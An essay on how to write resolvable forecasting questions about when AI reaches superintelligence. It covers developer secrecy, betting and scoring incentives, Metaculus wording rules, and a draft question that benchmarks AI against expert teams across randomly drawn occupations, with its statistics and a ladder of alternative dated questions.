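A developer may have a superintelligent system for months before any outsider can examine it. Anthropic has already restricted access to one model, Mythos, to a small group of partners such as large technology companies and banks. It later added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). METR's public review of Anthropic's research had key evidence redacted. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts showed outsiders selected products of a model they couldn't use.

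Governments can see more, but they may not share what they learn. In June 2026 Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and officials finished it by 1 August. Semafor reported that the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework, and that leading AI companies hadn't seen the details just before a briefing on it. The Hawley bill would go further by requiring developers to hand over a model's code, training data and internal settings on request. The tests would be classified, though, so the Energy Department could be sure that superintelligence existed while the public remained uncertain.

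If a developer keeps a superintelligent system secret, its arrival could be dated from when it first exists or from when the public learns of it. For a system finished in January 2030 and revealed in August, those dates are seven months apart. That is a quarter of the 28-month gap that Metaculus forecasters expect between weak AGI and superintelligence, and it could be most of a takeoff that lasts less than a year.

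Question writers can use the date a system becomes public or the date it first exists. Metaculus' harder AGI question uses the public date, which is easy to check but depends on a company's publicity plans as well as its technology. The earlier date is closer to what most people want to know, but to find it, a resolver has to wait for evidence from company records, a court case or a former employee, and then accept the developer's account of what an old version could do.

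Secrecy is also unfair to forecasters. Between January and August the developer's staff would know the answer, and any of them who bet on it would take money from people who didn't know. Their bets would make the market price more accurate, which is useful to everyone watching. But outsiders who expect to trade against insiders may stop trading, and then the price depends on whether an insider decides to reveal the answer by betting.

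### Getting paid after the event

A correct ruling is worth little to a forecaster who can't use the reward. The platform may have closed, money may have lost its value, or the forecaster may be dead. Let *p* be someone's probability that superintelligence arrives by a deadline, and *v* the value to them of a dollar in a world with superintelligence, compared with a dollar in a world without it. Suppose a market sells shares that pay $1 if superintelligence arrives. At a price of *q*, a buyer gains 1 − *q* with probability *p*, in a world where each dollar is worth *v*, and loses *q* with probability 1 − *p*. The most that a buyer should pay is

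q = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

The same formula applies to points. Under a common rule, the logarithmic score, a forecaster who answers *f* receives ln(f) if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. If points in the first case are worth only *v* times as much as in the second, the forecaster maximises the expected reward by answering *q*.

| Value of the reward if superintelligence arrives (*v*) | Best answer for someone who believes 20% | Best answer for someone who believes 50% |
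|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 33% | 67% |
| The same | 20% | 50% |
| Half as much | 11% | 33% |
| A fifth as much | 5% | 17% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows what *v* is. Money might be worth more after superintelligence if it opened up very profitable investments, and less if it made most goods free. For someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, *v* is zero, so *p* can't be inferred from that person's bets. This weakens Vasco Grilo's argument that people who turn down his $10,000 bet don't really believe in short timelines. Someone who is 80% sure that superintelligence will arrive by his deadline, but thinks money will then be worth a tenth as much, should pay at most 29 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does, and so should turn down an even bet.

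The prospect of dying before a question resolves biases forecasts in the opposite direction. Metaculus' superintelligence question can stay open until 2150, when a forecaster who is 40 today would be 164. Forecasters who care only about points awarded in their lifetime lose nothing by giving late dates too little probability, so their forecasts come out too early. The two biases could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. Long waits also discourage forecasters who have neither bias, because a later payment is worth less. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 61 cents now.

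For bets between two people, the simplest remedy is to pay the believer first. The sceptic pays $100 today, and the believer returns $200 if superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2029. Ignoring interest, this is fair to a believer who thinks there is a 50% chance it will arrive by then, and the believer gets the money while it is still useful. The sceptic bears the risk that the believer can't pay. Resolving the bet is also easier, because in most cases the resolver only has to confirm that superintelligence hasn't arrived.

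Platforms that award points can score forecasts early instead. One way is to replace a single question about 2040 with a series of questions about the end of each year, and to award points every January. Forecasters then get regular feedback from real events. However, short-term questions provide little information about distant years, and they are slow to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Until superintelligence arrives, forecasters who give it lower probabilities will score better each year, but only slightly. Someone who said 2% beats someone who said 4% by only 0.02 on the logarithmic score when the answer is no, while a yes would put the second forecaster 0.69 ahead.

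A platform could also keep the question about 2040 and score early forecasts against later ones. In 2029, for example, it could deduct (*f* − *g*)² points from a forecaster, where *f* is her 2026 forecast and *g* is the crowd's 2029 forecast. If she expects the later crowd to be honest and better informed, she does best by giving her real opinion, because she has no reason to expect the crowd's forecast to be above it rather than below it.

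There is still a small bias, because nobody collects if superintelligence arrives before 2029. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance by 2040. The platform can score her only if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2029, and in that case her probability of arrival by 2040 is 40/90, or about 44%. A crowd that shared her views would give that figure, so she should too. It understates her actual forecast by six points, which is much better than the table's answer of 0% for someone who expects the final reward to be worthless.

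The larger problem is that she earns points for agreeing with the crowd. If she believes 50% but expects the crowd to say 15% in 2029, she scores best by saying 15%, and the platform loses the dissenting view it might most need. The 2029 forecasters also need a reason to be honest, so the platform would have to score them against the crowd of 2032, and so on. Forecasting researchers have a variant called reciprocal scoring, in which two separate groups each try to predict the other's median. It makes collusion harder, but it still rewards agreement.

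Scoring forecasts against later forecasts also leaves "superintelligence" undefined. If people start using the word for weaker systems, as the US government already does, the crowd's forecasts will rise without any change in the technology, and a forecaster who predicted that rise would score well.

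## What would a resolvable question about superintelligence look like?

A platform may learn nothing from a badly worded question, even if it appoints a trustworthy resolver and pays its forecasters on time. Platforms have learned a lot about wording, mostly from questions that went wrong.

In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Gil separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones. An ambiguous question has no clear answer. For example, in 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of lab-grown meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sells" or even "restaurant". An arbiter settled the bet but wasn't certain the ruling was correct.

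A misaligned question can be resolved clearly, but its answer doesn't settle what people wanted to know. Traders on the betting site Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The contract accepted only the US Department of Defense as a source. North Korea launched a missile, but the department refused to confirm the details, so the bet resolved to no.

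Making a question easier to resolve often makes it miss what people care about, and vice versa. Nobody can apply Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though it describes what people care about, while a count of solved Erdős problems is easy to apply but describes something else. Gil suggests that some ambiguity can be worth keeping if a trusted arbiter can follow the spirit of the question.

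### The rules that platforms already have

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could say whether its conditions had been met. "Will superintelligence exist by 2035?" fails because a person who knew every fact about 2035 would still have to decide how much better than humans is "greatly" better. A question must also be practical to resolve, since real resolvers aren't clairvoyant. Metaculus usually rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

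Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against questions that depend on other questions and criteria that depend on somebody using a particular word. The existing superintelligence question depends on another question because it starts from weak AGI, and it comes close to depending on particular wording because it relies on media and historical consensus. The checklist allows exceptions, but these two choices cause much of the trouble with that question.

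Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or if events overturn one of its assumptions. Forecasters get no score in either case. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, even though people review them before they open.

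Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 questions and hired an expert to resolve 100 of them by hand. Three of the 100 needed annulling, which gives an estimated rate of 3.9%, with an uncertainty range of 1.1% to 8.4%. The AI-written questions may therefore be no better than Metaculus'. In one of the three cases, a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the figures, and in the other two, the named source never published them.

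Those questions were at most three months from their deadlines. A source with a 3% chance of disappearing each year has a 46% chance of disappearing within 20 years, so a question about superintelligence needs a fallback more than most questions do.

Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems* proposes treating a vague term as a formula with adjustable numbers. For example, HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) would mean a computer that outperforms the median employee in 95% of occupations, with at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the employee's cost. Forecasters who disagree about the term can then see which number they disagree about. Parallel Forecast's *Dictionary v0.3.0* is meant to save writers from defining the same terms repeatedly. It has 24 entries, including "intelligence explosion" but not superintelligence, and the *Dictionary*'s non-recommended terms include AGI. Parallel Forecast's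 *Guidelines* tell writers to cite the dictionary's version number, so that a later edit can't change what people have already forecast.

### A draft question

The question below is a new construction that applies this advice. No platform has posted it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Title | How many months after AI first matches typical professionals at computer-based work will it first beat expert teams nine times in ten? |
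| Occupations | Testers take the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations as of December 31, 2026, keep those whose work people can do entirely at a computer, and draw 20 at random. They keep the names secret. |
| Tasks | Practitioners in each occupation supply 150 difficult tasks from their own work. Each task takes a team up to two working days. |
| Human baseline | During 2027, ten teams of three leading experts do 15 tasks each, and 150 practitioners picked at random do one task each. Nobody may use an AI model released after December 31, 2021. Testers seal the results. |
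| Limits on the AI | 16 hours and $12,000 per task, in 2027 dollars, with no human help. |
| Judging | A rule or measurement decides which work is better, if one exists. Otherwise three specialists compare two unlabelled pieces of work and the majority decides. A tie is half a win. |
| AGI (starts the clock) | The release date of the first system to win at least 65 of the 150 comparisons with individual practitioners in at least 18 occupations. |
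| Superintelligence (stops the clock) | The release date of the first system to win at least 129 of the 150 comparisons with expert teams in at least 18 occupations. |
| Order | A system that reaches superintelligence also counts as AGI, so the answer can be zero but not negative. |
| Evidence | Every January, a testing body that takes no money from AI developers tests the three public systems it thinks strongest and publishes the scores. No other claim counts. |
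| Missing evidence | If the body misses two Januaries in a row, seven specialists named in advance decide whether any system would have passed. A pass needs six votes. If they can't meet, the question resolves as ambiguous. |
| End | If no system reaches AGI by December 31, 2040, Metaculus annuls the question. If superintelligence doesn't follow within 120 months, the answer is "more than 120 months". |

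The question's title leaves out "AGI" and "superintelligence" so that a government or company can't change the answer by renaming its products, and so that forecasters can't rely on the title and ignore the conditions.

Administrators only have to read a published score, which takes less than 15 minutes. The testing body does the hard work. Bosse and colleagues point out that a lack of reports is good evidence that a famous event didn't happen, but poor evidence about obscure events. The arrival of a superintelligence that nobody had tested could be an obscure event. If the testing body runs the test every January, it will publish a failing score when a system falls short, so administrators won't have to rely on a lack of reports.

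### Why these numbers

The baseline is a stock of finished work that experts produce without recent AI. Testers can store it and compare it with any later system's output, so they don't need to recreate the experts of an earlier year, which Genewein and colleagues' definition would require. The cutoff at the end of 2021 matches the year in Metaculus' existing question and comes before ChatGPT. Testers should collect the work soon, while many experts still remember how to do their jobs without a chatbot.

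If each expert earns $2,000 a day, a team costs $12,000 per task, and the 3,000 team tasks cost $36 million. The AI gets the same budget. Parallel Forecast's allowance of 10,000 times the human cost would come to $120 million per task, which no testing body could pay. The platform should open the question only after someone has funded the test and the testers have sealed the human work, because otherwise people would mostly be forecasting whether anyone will fund it.

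Winning 90% of comparisons is a convention for "greatly exceeds". In chess it corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, roughly the gap between the world champion and an ordinary international master. Requiring 18 of 20 occupations, rather than all 20, keeps one or two unusual ones, such as a job that people already do almost perfectly, from deciding the date.

The number of tasks depends on how sure a resolver wants to be. With only 20 tasks, a system that really wins 80% of the time would still win 18 or more about 21% of the time. Suppose testers want at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is 80%, and at most a 5% chance of failing one whose true rate is 90%. Luck alone pushes a result more than 1.645 standard errors in a given direction about 5% of the time, so the number of tasks is

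n = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8))²

The square roots are 0.4 and 0.3, so this is (1.645 × 0.7 / 0.1)², or about 133, which the draft rounds up to 150. The pass mark is 129 wins, or 86%, because a system with a true win rate of exactly 90% would miss a mark of 135 more than 40% of the time. At 129, both kinds of error are below 5%.

This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which isn't quite right because one weak team would make 15 of them easier. The draft uses ten teams instead of one for this reason. The AGI mark of 65 follows the same reasoning. A system exactly as good as typical practitioners would average 75 wins and reach 65 about 96% of the time.

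Testers can also stop early. A system that has lost 22 comparisons in an occupation can't win 129, and a system that has failed three occupations can't pass 18. One that wins half its comparisons would be ruled out after about 130 of them, which would save most of the judges' time.

About three-quarters of the probability in Metaculus' latest forecast of the gap falls within the 120-month limit. AI Impacts (2014) argues that the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman already, so one system might well pass both tests. casens also allowed for this by making the lowest answer less than 0.033 months (about a day).

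### Today's strongest systems

Forecasting is one of the few skills on which AI has recently been compared with the best humans. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the top system on its own ongoing benchmark as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system at parity wins about half its comparisons, so today's systems would fail the superintelligence test for any occupation that consists mainly of forecasting.

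The draft would also wrongly fail a system that forecasts far better than the experts. In the earlier example, the system correctly forecasts 80% and an expert says 70%. The system scores better only if the event happens, so it wins 80% of single-event comparisons and misses the pass mark. Each comparison therefore has to cover a block of events. With about 105 events per block, the system would win 90% of the blocks.

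For 150 blocks, testers would need almost 16,000 events. The expert whom Bosse and colleagues hired took 13 minutes per question, so resolving one question per event by hand would take about 3,400 hours. Automatic resolution would be much cheaper, but it was wrong in about 5% of cases.

Forecasting tasks also can't use a sealed baseline, because a system tested in 2030 would have access to the outcomes of 2027 events. The human teams therefore have to forecast the same new events at the same time as the AI. Some research tasks have the same problem, because the answer may be published before the test.

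The draft also needs to limit what counts as one system. Hindustan Times reports that the best AI forecasters combine models from different companies. Parallel Forecast defines a system as a single existing set of programs and the hardware it needs, which would include such a combination. But a company could also enter a different specialist AI for each occupation and call the collection one system. Each entrant should therefore have to submit one fixed package before learning anything about the occupations. The package can contain many models, as long as it chooses among them automatically.

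The AGI clock may also have started already. About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI existed, and some current system might match typical practitioners in 18 occupations. Metaculus once resolved a question about a Facebook feature as ambiguous because the company had introduced it before the question opened. To avoid an ambiguous resolution, the draft should accept a start date in the past. In the first round, testers should also run older models that are still available. Otherwise, if one system passed both tests in the first January, the answer would be zero even if an older model had reached AGI two years earlier.

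### A system that excels only at mathematics and code

Suppose a system outperforms every expert in mathematics and programming but is mediocre at everything else. If those skills decide 15% of the occupations on the list, it would pass about 3 of the 20, far short of the 18 required, so the draft would correctly not count it as superintelligent.

The draft question is less reliable at ruling out a system that is superhuman in most occupations but not nearly all of them, because a sample of 20 occupations is small. The table shows the chance that different systems would pass, assuming the testers measure each occupation perfectly.

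| Share of all listed occupations in which the system is good enough | Chance of passing 18 of 20 | Chance of passing 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 21% | 8% |
| 90% | 68% | 63% |
| 95% | 92% | 95% |

A system that falls short in a fifth of all occupations has a 21% chance of passing the original draft. Entering it again the next January wouldn't help, because the occupations stay the same, but a lucky draw would help every other system too. With 40 occupations and a pass mark of 36, the chance falls to 8%, while the strongest systems become slightly more likely to pass. The larger sample would double the cost of the expert work to $72 million. I think the extra cost is worth it, because breadth separates superintelligence from the narrow systems that already exist.

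### A secret system

In the earlier case, a superintelligence is finished in January 2030 and revealed in August. If AGI arrived in July 2028, the real gap is 18 months, but the answer under the draft is 25. If the developer never releases the system, the answer could be "more than 120 months". As with the North Korean missile, the question has a clear answer, but the answer depends on when the event is confirmed rather than when it happens.

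Developers could partly solve this by sending the testing body a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its files, on the day they finish it. The code reveals nothing about the model, but changing even one number in the files would produce a different code. If the developer submits the model later, the testers can confirm that the same model existed when the fingerprint was sent. The question can then use the date of the fingerprint for both AGI and superintelligence, or the release date if there is no fingerprint.

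This works only if the developer cooperates and eventually submits the model. However the question is worded, it can't be resolved by a system that nobody outside the company knows about. The question's title should therefore say "publicly tested AI", so that forecasters know they are predicting the first confirmed superintelligence. To estimate when the first secret one was built, a forecaster would have to subtract their own estimate of the delay between development and public confirmation.

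### A system that people can't follow

The judges may prefer the human team's work because they can't see why the AI's is better. Suppose the AI's work really is better every time, and each judge recognises this with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three judges get it right is

r² × (3 − 2r)

If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and a system that is always better would probably pass. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 78.4% of the time, and the same system would almost certainly fail. Judges with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes, which would make a majority little better than one judge.

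Testers can measure *r* by slipping in pairs of human work of known quality, such as a legal argument that won on appeal and one that lost. If the judges score below 80% in an occupation, the testers can replace that occupation with one from a reserve list they drew at the start. They can also give the judges more time and let them question both sides in writing, though a persuasive system might then win arguments it should lose.

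These checks can only show how well judges compare human work. Nobody has pairs of superhuman work with known quality, so *r* could drop sharply when judges compare such work. Replacing occupations also shifts the sample towards those whose work is easy to judge. A pass would still be good evidence of superintelligence in those occupations, but a failure might reflect the judges' limits. The repaired question is therefore more likely to resolve too late than too early.

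### One threshold or a ladder of dated questions

If a question fails the Clairvoyance Test, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several specific ones. For example, a writer might replace "Will the US decline as a world power?" with two questions: whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, and whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency. A writer could likewise replace a question about superintelligence with a series of questions whose conditions become increasingly demanding.

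*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, applies a similar idea to takeoff. One question is how long it will take for automation to rise from 15% of labour to 60%. The list measures automation by the reduction in hours people need to produce what they produced in 2023. It gives the question its highest rating for importance but marks it as possibly unresolvable, because estimating the hours would take a research project.

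The ladder below uses events that are easier to check. The dates are guesses, and a platform would adjust them until forecasters were uncertain about each one.

| Question | Deadline | Who publishes the answer | What a yes would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AIs take the first five places in a seasonal Metaculus Cup? | December 31, 2027 | Metaculus | Every skill except forecasting |
| Will one system solve 20 of the 51 Erdős problems that were still unsolved on October 29, 2026, under Epoch's rules? | December 31, 2028 | Epoch AI | Every skill except mathematics |
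| Will a public system pass the expert test in at least 1 of the 40 occupations? | December 31, 2029 | The testing body | Whether the skill is broad |
| Will one pass in at least 20 of the 40? | December 31, 2031 | The testing body | The other half |
| Will world real GDP in any year exceed its previous peak by more than 15%? | December 31, 2035 | The World Bank | Whether AI caused it |
| Will a public system pass in at least 36 of the 40 occupations? | December 31, 2035 | The testing body | Work that people can't judge, and physical work |

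Each question resolves independently, so if nobody funded the occupation tests, three of the six would still have answers, whereas the single question would have none. The ladder also records partial progress, while a single threshold gives a system that passes 35 occupations the same result as one that passes none. Forecasters would get their first result within about a year, when they might otherwise wait ten years to learn how well they did.

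Asking the same question at several thresholds makes contradictions easier to spot. Anyone who gives a 30% chance that a system will pass in 36 occupations by 2035 must give at least a 30% chance that one will pass in 20 by then. Metaculus can group such questions on one page, but it doesn't force the forecasts to be consistent.

The main drawback of using several questions is that most of them aren't about superintelligence. Different systems could win the Metaculus Cup, solve the Erdős problems and speed up the economy. A minister who wants to know when superintelligence will arrive would have to infer a date from the combined forecasts, and two ministers could infer different dates. Whoever chooses the questions also decides which abilities matter, whereas a random draw of occupations leaves that to chance.

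Gil also warns that asking several related questions can spread forecasters' limited attention too thinly. Since people on sites like Metaculus forecast partly out of interest, as Gil notes, the long rules of the single question might put them off too. AI forecasters reduce both problems because they don't get bored. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The ladder consists of ordinary questions, while a question about the gap between AGI and superintelligence is conditional on AGI.

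Six questions are also too few to show who is good at forecasting. By the earlier Brier-score calculation, it would take about 340 unrelated events to tell a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60%. The six questions on a ladder would provide even less information than six unrelated ones, because fast AI progress would tend to make them all resolve yes together.

A platform can use both, with the 36-occupation question at the top of the ladder. The ladder has no question about the gap between AGI and superintelligence, but Metaculus' conditional pairs could provide a rough one. Forecasters would estimate the chance that a public system beats expert teams in 36 occupations by the end of 2033, first assuming that one matches typical practitioners by the end of 2030, and then assuming that none does. Metaculus would score the estimate whose assumption came true and annul the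 other. A first estimate of 60% would mean that forecasters think superintelligence is more likely than not by the end of 2033 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, but it wouldn't show how many months they expect between the two.
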